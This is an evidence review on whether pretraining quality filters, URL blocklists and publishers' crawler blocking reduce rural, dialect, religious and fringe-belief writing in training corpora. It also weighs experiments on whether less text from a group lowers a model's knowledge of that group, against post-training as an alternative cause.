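Developers have largely stopped using GPT-3's filter, and no published study seems to have rerun the school newspaper test on FineWeb-Edu's or DCLM's classifier. One obstacle is that Gururangan and colleagues released their filter and each school's average score, but withheld the articles for privacy because minors wrote them. Anyone testing another filter would have to collect the newspapers again.

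The older result may not apply to newer filters. GPT-3's filter scored school articles about sports much higher, while FineWeb-Edu sharply reduces the share of sports pages. Length may also affect FineWeb-Edu's classifier less, because it can process only a limited amount of text at once. But the classifier favors Wikipedia's style, which suggests that personal writing is still at a disadvantage. DCLM's classifier may well not penalize personal writing, because its conversational reference corpus is full of "I" and "you". These are inferences from how the filters work, and none is based on rural pages.

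*AboutMe* provides some evidence on social class but not on rural life, because it records only the country or world region of each website. It matched the occupations that website owners gave for themselves to survey ratings of their prestige. Under five quality filters that compare pages with a reference corpus, more prestigious occupations had higher average scores. The correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.23, so prestige accounts for roughly 3% to 5% of the variation in average scores between occupations.

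Filter scores had even less to do with pay. Of those five filters, only the one based on perplexity showed a significant link with salary. When the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages was dropped, the filter using GPT-3's mixture removed 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of realtors', the highest rates of any occupation. Their websites mostly advertise services, so the subject and purpose of a page may explain its score better than its owner's status does. *AboutMe* also reused the classifier that Gururangan and colleagues had built, changing only the examples of good writing, so the two studies are not fully independent evidence.

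### African American Language under 16 filters

The closest recent evidence on how filters treat a variety of English comes from *Data Caricatures*, in which Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) studied African American Language, a variety with its own grammar that many African Americans speak. They ran 16 filters on equal numbers of web pages that a dialect classifier had labelled as African American Language and as White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the filters gave lower average scores to the pages labelled African American Language.

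The 16 filters included the classifiers behind FineWeb-Edu and DCLM. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their example of good writing, so at least one of the two newer classifiers must be among the other 13. The Wikipedia-based exceptions are surprising, and they show how hard it is to predict a filter's effect from its reference corpus.

Finished corpora show a similar pattern. The dialect classifier labelled about 0.03% of FineWeb documents as African American Language but only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu documents, roughly a thirtyfold drop. The share was 0.12% in RefinedWeb and 0.01% in DCLM's corpus, which follows RefinedWeb's rules but draws on different crawls.

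These comparisons have a serious weakness, because the dialect classifier often mislabels web pages. Three native speakers of African American Language checked a sample of its labels in C4. They found features of the language in only 23% of the pages labelled with the highest confidence (a probability of at least 0.9). Many of the mislabelled pages were lists of search terms or rappers' names. A filter that rejected such lists would seem biased against African American Language even though it was working as intended.

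Length could also distort the comparison, since the pages labelled as African American Language were about 35% shorter on average. Deas and colleagues also ran the filters on more reliable examples, including transcripts of recorded conversations, but compared these only with song lyrics and tweets in the same variety. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the conversations higher than both other sources, which suggests that many filters rate natural speech above lyrics or social media posts. The test does not show how they would score similar conversations in mainstream English.

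The connection with rural writing is indirect. Deas and colleagues note that some features of African American Language also occur in the English of white Southerners. A filter that penalised those features could therefore affect rural Southern writers of any race. But many speakers of African American Language live in cities, and many rural people write standard English. No one seems to have run the same 16 filters on Appalachian English or any other mainly rural variety.

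### How well do models serve rural users?

Even if filters remove some rural writing, users will only notice if models give them worse answers. Researchers have published several relevant tests since 2025, but none seems to measure how well models serve rural users who write in their own words.

*LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025), the test with the most rural material, covers local knowledge. It has 14,782 questions about 526 US counties, written using official statistics, local news and local Reddit forums. About 3,800 concern rural counties, 4,200 suburban ones and 6,800 urban ones. A numerical answer, such as a county's median income, counted as correct only if it was within 2% of the true figure, a standard few residents would meet. The best of the 13 models tested, all from 2024 and 2025, answered 56.8% of the non-numerical questions correctly, and no model got more than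 15.5% of the numerical ones right.

These main results combine all three kinds of county, so they show that models do poorly on questions about local places in general, but not whether they do worse on rural ones. Web search did not reliably improve scores. On non-numerical questions, it raised Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 52.5% to 56.8% but lowered OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 47.0% to 35.6%.

Gao and colleagues blame the design of the models for the poor numerical results, because larger models did not do consistently better. Missing training data could also explain this, since a larger model cannot learn a fact that its corpus lacks. Separating the two causes would require comparing models trained on different corpora, which they did not do.

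*LocalBench* reports that its benchmark underrepresents rural counties with little online presence. In such places, filtering may matter less than the fact that nobody put the information online.

*Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (2026) covers only urban areas. It found that models almost stopped inventing venues when given verified local data, which suggests that missing information had caused most of the inventions. But all five models still overlooked nearly a fifth of the venues they could have recommended, so better data would fix only part of the problem. The experiment supplied the data when the models were answering, so it doesn't show whether a pretraining filter had removed that information earlier.

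For *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality*, Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 for 9,600 nursing plans for a heart patient who becomes upset after a nurse fails to insert a drip. They varied only the patient's age, sex, income, education and whether the patient lived in an urban or rural area. Experienced nurses rated 500 of the plans from 1 to 5. Plans for urban patients scored 0.22 points higher for completeness and 0.14 higher for applicability, but 0.09 lower for safety.

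These differences are small compared with an average rating of 4.47, and the model did not consistently give disadvantaged patients worse plans. Plans for low-income patients were rated 0.33 points more complete than those for middle-income patients. The study also used a single scenario and an old model. Most importantly, it tested what GPT-4 wrote *about* a patient described as rural, and the prompts contained no rural person's own language. Bai and colleagues suggest that the model learned social patterns from its training data, but they did not test this.

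Studies of dialect measure how systems respond to the way a user writes. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared how often AI agents completed tasks for speakers of African American English and of Standard American English. The success rate was nearly 12 percentage points lower for African American English speakers aged 35 to 54, and 19 points lower for those aged 55 and over. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) found that Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, gave incorrect answers more often to questions in African American, Indian and Singaporean English.

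The researchers who audited Rufus think that training the assistant to handle a few common grammatical patterns, such as leaving out "is" or "are", could greatly improve its answers to prompts in African American and Singaporean English. This training might well fix the errors without any change to the pretraining filters. But it wouldn't show whether the filters had caused them, because a model can also fail on a dialect that its filters kept if the original crawl contained very little of it.

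## What happens to pages about occult, alternative and conspiracy beliefs?

Nobody appears to have measured how many occult, alternative-health or conspiracy pages survive quality filters, though the published rules of open filters do not single these pages out. GPT-3's quality filter gave reliable and unreliable news almost the same scores. Since 2023 many reliable news publishers have begun to block the crawlers that collect training text, which probably raises the share of unreliable news in what the crawlers can still collect.

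### A category that is hard to draw

Occult, alternative and conspiracy beliefs have little in common except that other people call them fringe. A witch's website might describe seasonal rituals, a homeopath's might list treatments and prices, and a flat-Earth site might argue at length about photographs of the horizon. A quality filter could easily keep one and drop another, and no audit has sampled such pages as a group.

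Companies that sort websites so that schools and offices can block them classify pages about occult and alternative beliefs differently. Microsoft defines cult sites by their members' passion for beliefs "different from those that are socially accepted", a definition broad enough to include early Christianity. Stormshield's *New EWC URL categories without any equivalence with former categories* puts numerology and fortune telling in the same category as astrology, but excludes cults and organised religions from it. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) uses a scheme that puts "Paranormal" under entertainment, along with comic books and films.

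It is hard to tell from audits by topic how filters treat pages about fringe beliefs, because the same topics also cover mainstream pages. Filtering the WebOrganizer corpus with FineWeb-Edu raised religion's share and cut entertainment's. A page about contacting the dead could count as either, since WebOrganizer's religion label includes spirituality. Homeopathy presumably counts as health, whose share also rose, but pages from hospitals and medical journals could account for all of that increase.

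### Psychics, witches and naturopaths

The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from *AboutMe*, which analysed 780 self-described roles that each occur on at least 1,000 sites. Four alternative roles are among those that some filters kept most often. The table compares these four roles with the average for all individuals' pages.

| Role | Filter | Pages kept | Average for individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
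| Hypnotherapist | CLD3 (language identification) | 25% | 12% |
| Psychic | CLD3 (language identification) | 23% | 12% |
| Witch | langdetect (language identification) | 96% | 92% |
| Naturopath | langdetect (language identification) | 95% | 92% |
| Hypnotherapist | Gopher's rules on length, repetition and symbols | 84% | 74% |

Most of these results only mean that software easily recognised the pages as English. Langdetect keeps about 91% of all pages, so it keeps witches' pages only slightly more often than average. The result for Gopher's rules does concern quality, but counsellors' and psychotherapists' pages passed about as often as hypnotherapists'. Therapists of all kinds probably write long pages of ordinary prose, which those rules favour.

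The five quality filters that compare pages with a reference corpus are more informative, although psychics, witches, naturopaths and hypnotherapists don't appear among the ten most retained or ten most removed roles for any of them. When each filter dropped the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages, the tenth most removed role lost between 12% and 21% of its pages, depending on the filter, so none of these four roles can have lost a larger share under that filter.

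For the strict top-tenth cutoff, *AboutMe* lists the roles whose pages survived most often but not those whose pages survived least often, so there is no such limit. Psychics' pages could have survived at the average rate or hardly at all. This is the most important gap because newer filters such as FineWeb-Edu's are strict.

The method also works better for some beliefs than for others. Psychics and naturopaths often sell a service, which gives them a reason to say what they do. Few people introduce themselves as conspiracy theorists, and people who post conspiracy theories only on forums have no "about" page.

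### Scores that do not track the truth

Quality filters might remove conspiracy pages if they could detect false claims. Gururangan and colleagues tested this indirectly with their rebuilt version of GPT-3's filter. They scored about 9,900 articles from news outlets that the organisation Media Bias/Fact Check rates high for factual accuracy, and 7,700 from outlets it rates low.

A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of the two sets of scores gave a p-value of 0.085, so the difference between them was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. The test compares the share of each group that falls below every possible cutoff and measures the largest gap.

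A non-significant result can hide a real difference when the sample is small, but this sample was large. If the test used all the articles, the p-value implies a largest gap of about

1.26 × √(1/9,900 + 1/7,700) = 0.019

where 1.26 is the value that corresponds to p = 0.085. So wherever a developer had put the cutoff, the shares of reliable and unreliable articles that passed would have differed by at most about 2 percentage points. That could still matter under a very strict cutoff, where it might be the difference between keeping 5% and 7%. It is far too small for the filter to work as a screen against falsehood.

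One would expect this from a classifier that counts words, because an invented story about a vaccine and an accurate one share most of their vocabulary and both read like news. The reference corpus may also have contained unorthodox beliefs. Gururangan and colleagues list L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, among the most common authors in Books3, but they do not say which of his books it includes, and he also wrote a lot of fiction.

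The test provides less evidence about conspiracy writing outside the news. The ratings apply to whole outlets, so many articles from unreliable outlets may be accurate. A forum post about secret chemicals in aircraft trails is usually short, personal and addressed to other readers. The filter gave low scores to opinion pieces with those features regardless of subject, so it might reject the post for the same reasons it would reject one about gardening.

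### Blocklists that leave out sects and astrology

A developer who wanted to remove such pages deliberately could filter them by web address, using a ready-made list. Université Toulouse Capitole's *UT1 Blacklists* (2017) sorts websites into categories that network managers can block separately. According to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), schools are its usual users, and both people and automated tools add sites to it. Builders of training corpora now commonly use it too, mostly for its list of pornographic sites.

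An October 2024 copy of the list includes these categories:

| Category | Entries | Does RefinedWeb block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 4,642,992 | Yes |
| Aggressive sites | 394 | Yes |
| Fake news | 1,085 | No |
| Sect | 145 | No |
| Astrology | 29 | No |
| Religious associations | 1 | No |

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* lists the ten categories its developers chose: adult sites, sites with some adult content, aggressive sites, phishing, dating, two kinds of gambling site, file hosting, chat, and sites connected with attacks that overload servers. The developers wanted to remove adult material, harmful sites and spam. They avoided judging the text of a page at this stage, partly because earlier research had found that toxicity classifiers remove too much writing by minorities.

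FineWeb very probably doesn't block sites about sects or astrology either. Penedo and colleagues describe its blocklist as a way to remove adult content and cite RefinedWeb for the approach. *GneissWeb* (2025), which presents a corpus built from FineWeb, describes the step in the same way.

Some alternative-belief sites could still be on the blocklists that RefinedWeb uses. Its developers describe the "aggressive" category as covering hate and racism, so it might well include an antisemitic conspiracy site. Other sites could be listed by mistake. When the developers tried the blocklist on 832 million pages, it matched 6.04 million (0.73%). They checked every site with more than 4,000 matches and removed some harmless ones from the list, including blogging platforms. A small witchcraft blog wrongly placed on the adult list would have had too few matches to be checked.

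Even if a developer switched on the sect, astrology and fake-news categories, they would add only about 1,260 entries to the list's 4.6 million. The effect could be larger, because a single site in the RefinedWeb test had as many as 79,000 pages. But most writing about astrology or conspiracies is presumably on sites that the list has never included. The categories remain easy to use, and OpenWrt, which makes software for internet routers, still offered all of them in April 2026.

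### Ratings that reward educational writing

Filtering by language-model ratings is a less obvious way to remove these pages, because the developer doesn't have to intend to exclude any belief. Few schools teach tarot or homeopathy, so a practitioner's guide to either would probably fail FineWeb-Edu's curriculum-based rubric. But the rubric doesn't assess truth, and a well-organised page about the history of astrology might pass. The model that produced the ratings may also have marked pages down for claims it treated as false, without being instructed to.

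No one seems to have scored a set of occult or conspiracy pages with this classifier. Since style alone can change a score, a fair test would compare the scores of paired pages with similar length and style, such as a guide to homeopathic remedies and a guide to ordinary medicines.

A lower cutoff would probably keep some of these pages. *GneissWeb* notes that a second version of FineWeb-Edu accepts pages with a score of 2. That version keeps 5.4 trillion tokens, about four times as many as the standard one.

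*QuRating* (2024) provides some measured results for a similar method. Its researchers asked GPT-3.5 which of two texts was better on a given criterion, such as educational value, and trained a smaller model to turn such judgements into ratings. They applied the ratings to the *AboutMe* pages and selected 10% of them. A page's chance of selection was proportional to

e^(*s*/*τ*)

where *s* is its rating and *τ*, the "temperature", sets how much ratings matter. With *τ* = 2, the value they used, a page two standard deviations above average is about 2.7 times as likely to be the next one chosen as an average page.

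Selecting for educational value kept 18% of pathologists' pages and 6% of pages by self-described bands. No occult or alternative-health role was among the five most or five least favoured. If the analysis covered the same roles as *AboutMe*, the selection must have kept between about 7% and 17% of pages for each occult or alternative-health role, so none came close to disappearing.

This reassuring result holds only for the milder version of the method. When the researchers instead kept only the highest-rated pages, as FineWeb-Edu's cutoff does, the differences between groups became far larger. They also noticed that some pages scored well because they were about education, such as pages on schools and universities, even though they taught nothing. A homeopathy college's page might therefore score higher than a homeopath's, although nobody has checked.

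Newer ratings may take truth into account. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) rates text on 20 dimensions, and its definition of factual accuracy includes an "absence of unsupported claims". Selecting pages by that dimension would probably remove many conspiracy theories. It could also count against a sincere account of a miracle or a spell, while a neutral article reporting that some people believe in such things might pass.

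### Reliable publishers leave the crawl

Publishers also decide what ends up in a corpus. A website can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages they may collect. Crawlers don't have to comply, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite studies showing that those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl generally do. After OpenAI announced in August 2023 that its training crawler, GPTBot, would respect these files, many publishers began to block it.

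Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked the million most visited websites in September 2025 and found that about 10.6% blocked GPTBot completely and 9.5% blocked Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot. They also examined 3,668 news outlets rated by Media Bias/Fact Check and, separately, about 15,200 websites that an earlier study had classified by whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared them on Twitter.

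| Group | Share that blocks GPTBot |
|---|---|
| News outlets with high factual reporting | 55.4% |
| News outlets with mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| News outlets with low factual reporting | 3.7% |
| Politically neutral news outlets | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning news outlets | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning news outlets | 4.1% |
| Websites that both parties' voters share | 18.5% |
| Websites that mostly Democrats share | 7.3% |
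| Websites that mostly Republicans share | 7.0% |

The gap between the last three groups is recent. In September 2022, about 3% of sites blocked CCBot, whether their audience was balanced or partisan.

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found much the same in a sample that explicitly includes conspiracy and pseudoscience sites. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable news sites blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites was 23% in September 2023. Both studies rely on Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, so they are not independent evidence.

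Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that roughly 45% of reputable sites and 4% of misinformation sites block CCBot. If a crawl of 90 reputable articles and 10 misinformation articles lost articles at those rates, about 50 and 10 would remain. Misinformation's share would rise from 10% to 16%, although its amount would fall slightly. A quality filter that cannot tell the two apart would leave this shift in the model's training data.

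Some misinformation sites block AI crawlers by not returning the pages they request, which robots.txt files don't show. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested two of Anthropic's crawler names, 9.8% of misinformation sites and 16.9% of reputable ones blocked both. The real difference in access between the two groups may therefore be smaller than their robots.txt files suggest.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also looked for the shift in FineWeb. Between its 2020 and 2025 releases, the share of tokens from highly factual news outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26%, while the share from websites with strongly partisan audiences rose from 27.7% to 31.0%. The size of the second change is uncertain because the paper elsewhere reports increases of 54.6% for left-wing sites and 43.5% for right-wing ones. Those increases compare different periods, but they are still hard to reconcile with an overall rise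 of about 12%. All the figures are consistent with the shift, but the researchers do not claim that blocking caused it, and partisan sites may simply have published more.

"Partisan" here describes who shares a site, and many such sites have nothing to do with conspiracies. The word pairs most typical of sites on the left include "Student" with "Yale" and "Grants" with "NIH", the US medical research agency. Those most typical of sites on the right include "Jesus" with "God" and "Faith" with "God". The withdrawal of mainstream news may therefore be raising the share of conservative Christian writing as well as that of unreliable news, though the study did not measure religious text separately.

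Blocking affects some models more than others. Common Crawl's older snapshots still hold pages that publishers have since closed off. More than 20% of FineWeb-Edu's pre-2024 tokens came from pages that their sites had closed to Common Crawl by August 2025. Companies can also pay for access. *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Washington Post* and *Le Monde* admit OpenAI's crawlers under licensing agreements but refuse others. The shift towards unreliable sources is therefore probably greatest for developers who rely on recent public crawls and cannot afford licences.

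## Does having less text from a group make a model understand it less?

Models answer factual questions less accurately when fewer pages in their training text cover the subject, and one retraining experiment indicates that the shortage of pages causes the drop in accuracy. It is less certain that the same holds for a community's language and outlook, because none of the main experiments removed a community's own writing. Post-training also changes how models answer, and it could make a model serve a group badly even if no filter had removed that group's text.

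### The steps from a filter to a worse answer

The case against filters depends on the claim that when a filter removes much of a group's writing, the model learns less about the group, or learns a distorted picture of it, and so gives its members worse answers.

| Step | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The filter removes the group's writing | Members' pages survive less often than other pages | Members' pages survive as often as others |
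| The model reads less of that writing | Fewer of the group's tokens in the training run | As many tokens as before, or more |
| The model learns less, or learns a distorted version | Otherwise identical models differ on the group's facts, language or views | Removing random pages does as much damage |
| Members get worse answers | The difference remains after post-training | Post-training removes the difference, or causes it on its own |

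Removing some of a group's text from a corpus doesn't always reduce how much of it a model is trained on. Developers often fix the number of training tokens in advance, and then the group's share of the corpus matters more than the amount of its text. In a training run of 29 billion tokens, the length that Wettig and colleagues used, a model would be trained on about 1.4 billion religious tokens at religion's share before filtering and about 2.3 billion at its higher share after FineWeb-Edu's filter, even though that filter discards most religious text.

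Filtering may therefore not make a model understand religion as a topic less. It could still reduce the model's understanding of believers' own writing, if that writing makes up a smaller share of the text after filtering, and of any other group whose share falls. The amount of text left also matters when a developer uses every remaining page, because the developer can then train on more text only by repeating pages.

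### Facts that few pages mention

The best evidence that models learn less from less text concerns simple facts. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and over 55% when there were around 10,000.

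People who could read the background text did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions aren't simply harder. To test whether missing documents cause wrong answers, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, then trained it again after deleting every document they had matched to a sample of questions (about 30% of the corpus). Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but changed little on questions that had few, because the original model already got most of those wrong.

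Part of the drop could be because the second model trained for 30% fewer steps. The matching was also rough. When the researchers checked 300 of the matched documents by hand, 33% contained the answer and another 27% contained something relevant.

The BLOOM figures allow a rough estimate of what a filter might cost. Accuracy rose by about 30 points over a thousandfold increase in documents, or 10 points for each tenfold increase. If a filter removed 85% of the documents about a subject and nothing made up for the loss, the fall in accuracy would be about

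10 × log₁₀(1 / 0.15) = 8 points

This assumes a steady trend and a model trained on only 15% as many documents on the subject as before. On the same evidence, filtering may reduce a model's knowledge of a large church more than its knowledge of a tiny sect, because the model may never have learned much about the sect. For such groups, the shortage of pages on the web matters more than the filter.

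Search can make up for some missing knowledge. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models three paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia, accuracy improved at every level of rarity, and most for rare facts. This helps a user who asks when a denomination was founded, but it helps much less if search finds only pages by outsiders.

Understanding a community also takes more than facts of this kind. Someone who understands Pentecostals can tell a testimony from a sermon and knows which questions would offend. Kandpal and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to other tasks. *CoLoTa* (2025) tests commonsense reasoning about obscure people and things, and notes that earlier work had concentrated on memorised facts. Reasoning about an obscure person is still very different from following a community's way of speaking.

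### Removing or adding one kind of text

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, came closer to measuring the effect of real filters. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered versions of C4 and The Pile, then fine-tuned them (trained them further on examples of a task) and tested them. The table shows how question-answering performance changed compared with a model trained on the full corpus. The filter rows are for C4, and the last two rows are for The Pile.

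| Change to the training text | Text left | Biomedical questions | Questions about books | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest toxicity filter | 61% | −2.5% | −1.4% | −2.7% |
| Mildest quality filter | 91% | +6.1% | −2.2% | +2.5% |
| Strictest quality filter | 46% | +1.7% | −6.7% | +0.7% |
| No PubMed (biomedical papers) | 85% | −5.8% | +3.9% | −1.2% |
| No Common Crawl | 73% | −4.6% | −2.9% | −4.8% |

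Quality filtering improved models' average performance even when it removed over half the text, so less text does not always make a model worse. But the same filter made models worse at questions about books, even though its examples of good writing included books. A filter's examples of good writing therefore don't reliably predict which subjects a model will get worse at.

Removing PubMed lowered scores on biomedical questions more than any other removal did, as expected if less text on a subject means less understanding of it. But removing The Pile's academic papers raised scores on academic questions by 2.2%, while removing Common Crawl lowered them by 5.9%. The researchers suggest that general web pages, which are plentiful, cover much of the same material. If so, a model trained without a church's own website could still learn what the church teaches, in other people's words, from encyclopedias,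 newspapers and critics.

Differences of a few percent in this table may be noise. For example, models trained without PubMed scored 3.9% better on questions about books, which is hard to explain except as chance.

The toxicity result is more consistent. The more text Longpre and colleagues removed for toxicity, the worse their models became at recognising toxic language. Models recognised it best when the filter instead removed the pages rated least toxic. All the models were fine-tuned on the task, but this did not make up for what pretraining had left out. Similarly, a model trained on little text abusing Muslims might be worse at recognising such abuse, so toxicity filtering could harm as well as help the people it is supposed to protect.

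In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4, to which they added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of the total. As their share rose, the models got steadily better at detecting toxicity.

A small experiment in the same paper suggests why. A network has to store more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so concepts overlap. The researchers measured the overlap of a concept *i* as its closest resemblance to any other concept:

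overlap of *i* = largest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other concepts *j*

Each *v* is the direction, scaled to length 1, along which the network represents a concept. An overlap of 0 means that the concept is entirely separate from the others, and 1 means that the network does not distinguish it from some other concept. The researchers trained tiny networks on artificial sequences and made one kind of sequence rare. The rare kind overlapped more with the others, and the overlap shrank as they added more examples. If large models behave the same way, a model trained on little text by Jehovah's Witnesses might partly confuse them with other Christians or with cults, though nobody has shown this for a real community.

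Models trained on 4chan posts also produced more toxic text, but they were easier to correct in post-training. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one of the paper's two tests.

| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
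| Weak steering of the model's internal activity | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Adding 4chan text helped steering most when it made up around 10% of the training data, and helped less at higher shares. All these scores come from Perspective, the classifier that too readily flags text mentioning Muslims, so its biases could explain part of any difference.

Many people would call 4chan a fringe community, so this is one of the few experiments to vary how much of such a community's writing a model is trained on. But Li, Chen and colleagues measured only toxicity and general ability, not whether the models had become better at understanding 4chan users' slang, jokes or beliefs.

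### What benchmark averages leave out

A filter may make a model understand a community less well without lowering the benchmark scores that developers use to choose filters. Wettig and colleagues' results for their 1-billion-parameter models show how far different measures can diverge.

| Measure | Unfiltered | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine tests | 51.6% | 54.2% | 55.1% |
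| Easy school science (ARC-Easy) | 62.2% | 71.9% | 71.4% |
| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 71.3% | 69.9% | 70.5% |
| Reasoning about social situations (Social IQa) | 49.9% | 47.9% | 50.7% |
| Perplexity on held-out text | 12.1 | 14.7 | 14.0 |

FineWeb-Edu's filter made the model much better at school science and slightly worse at everyday physical and social reasoning. The model's average test score rose, but so did its perplexity on the held-out text, which means that the average probability (geometric mean) it gave to the correct next token fell by about 18%.

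Higher perplexity shows that a model is less familiar with some text, but not necessarily that it understands less. Some of the text that the filtered model predicted badly may have been advertising or menus, and users lose nothing if a model imitates those badly. The figure also averages over all the held-out text, so the model could have done better or worse than average on sermons and farming forums.

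The strongest evidence against the idea that less text leads to less understanding seems to come from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The team, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, wanted models that lacked knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. The list caught 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a short final stage. Scores on general tests barely differed, although EleutherAI's accompanying blog post reports slight losses on MMLU under the strictest filter. This surprised the researchers, because the filter had also removed a great deal of harmless text.

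The general scores shouldn't reassure a community much, because those tests cover school and university subjects, common sense and reading comprehension, and would hardly register the loss of a denomination's writing. On the subject the researchers removed, scores fell close to the level of guessing. The experiment therefore supports the claim that missing text leads to missing knowledge, and it shows that a model can lose a whole subject while its general scores still look good. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, argue more broadly that current evaluation practices hide failures on rare knowledge.

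Deleting a subject is also much more drastic than what quality filters do to a community's text. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every relevant document, whereas FineWeb-Edu and DCLM keep a good deal of religious text. Even the "unfiltered" model in *Deep Ignorance* was trained mainly on the DCLM corpus, which had already been through a quality filter, so the comparison can't show how much understanding was lost to that earlier filter.

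The effect of filtering may also depend on model size. *The Magic Correlations* (Fan, Paparas and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on FineWeb-Edu with models trained on the less selective RefinedWeb. On four tests of whether one statement follows from another, FineWeb-Edu raised accuracy by 5.0 points in models with 240 million parameters but lowered it by 4.4 points in models with 1 billion. On science questions, it raised accuracy by similar amounts in the smaller and larger models (2.1 and 2.5 points). The larger models were also trained on more text (52 billion tokens rather than 12 billion), so size may not be the only reason for the reversal.

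Most of the relevant experiments used models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the ones people usually talk to. Having less text from a group might harm a large model's understanding less, because it can learn more from each page, or it might harm it more, because a large model could have learned details that a small one would miss anyway.

### Post-training as a rival explanation

If a chatbot treats a believer's question awkwardly, the cause could be its post-training rather than any filter. The most useful evidence on this comes from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, in which Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared models from before and after post-training. They gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys and compared the models' answers with those of 60 groups of Americans.

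For each question they took the probability that a model gave to every answer and calculated how far that probability would have to move to match the group's real answers:

match = 1 − distance / (number of answers − 1)

Suppose half of a group answers "a great deal" and half "a fair amount", on a scale with four answers. If a model puts all its probability on "a fair amount", half of that probability would have to move one step to match the group. The distance is 0.5, and the match is 1 − 0.5/3, or 0.83. The researchers averaged the match over all the questions.

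| Model | Attend services more than weekly | Never attend | Protestants | Atheists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| j1-grande (pretraining only) | 0.807 | 0.804 | 0.811 | 0.772 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta (post-trained) | 0.793 | 0.795 | 0.797 | 0.770 |
| davinci (pretraining only) | 0.784 | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.759 |
| text-davinci-001 (post-trained) | 0.708 | 0.712 | 0.712 | 0.706 |
| text-davinci-002 (post-trained) | 0.750 | 0.768 | 0.755 | 0.765 |
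| text-davinci-003 (post-trained) | 0.689 | 0.700 | 0.694 | 0.713 |

All four models that were only pretrained, including two that the table leaves out, matched the most frequent worshippers slightly better than people who never attend, while all five post-trained models matched them slightly worse. If filtering had removed the views of devout Americans, one would expect the gap to appear before post-training, but it appears only in the post-trained models. The researchers list frequent worshippers among the groups that every model matched poorly, but the pretrained-only models matched people who never attend about equally poorly.

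The two j1-grande models from AI21 Labs give the clearest comparison, because one is a tuned version of the other. Tuning lowered the match by 0.014 for frequent worshippers and by 0.009 for people who never attend services. OpenAI's models are harder to compare, because text-davinci-002 was built on a pretrained model other than davinci.

These gaps are tiny. Post-training moved most of the models' answers away from those of every group, and only slightly further from those of the devout. Part of the reason is that post-trained models can concentrate their probability on one answer. Text-davinci-003 typically put over 99% of its probability on a single answer, while members of any real group disagree with one another. The shift also wasn't uniform, since text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 still gave relatively conservative answers on religion.

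The people who supply examples and ratings are a plausible cause. Almost none of the raters in OpenAI's published description at the time were 65 or over, and Santurkar and colleagues think very religious people may also be hard to recruit through the usual agencies. They say they can't confirm this because OpenAI has not published who rated its commercial models.

A model's default opinions also differ from what it knows about a group. The researchers instructed models to answer 500 contentious questions as members of particular groups. In the role of a Protestant, j1-grande scored 0.866 and its tuned version 0.850. In the role of an atheist, they scored 0.799 and 0.809. The tuned model could still portray Protestants better than atheists, so it had evidently learned something about Protestants in pretraining. Such instructions narrowed the gaps between groups for some models but did not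 close them.

All these models date from 2023 or earlier, and the surveys covered only Americans. Answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what a model writes in conversation, so the results can't establish how current chatbots treat religious users.

Evidence from other tasks suggests that neither pretraining nor fine-tuning fully overrides the other. Longpre and colleagues pretrained models on web text from different years, then fine-tuned them on data from the year they would be tested on. Out-of-date pretraining text still lowered scores, though a one-year gap in pretraining lowered them only about a seventh as much as a one-year gap in fine-tuning.

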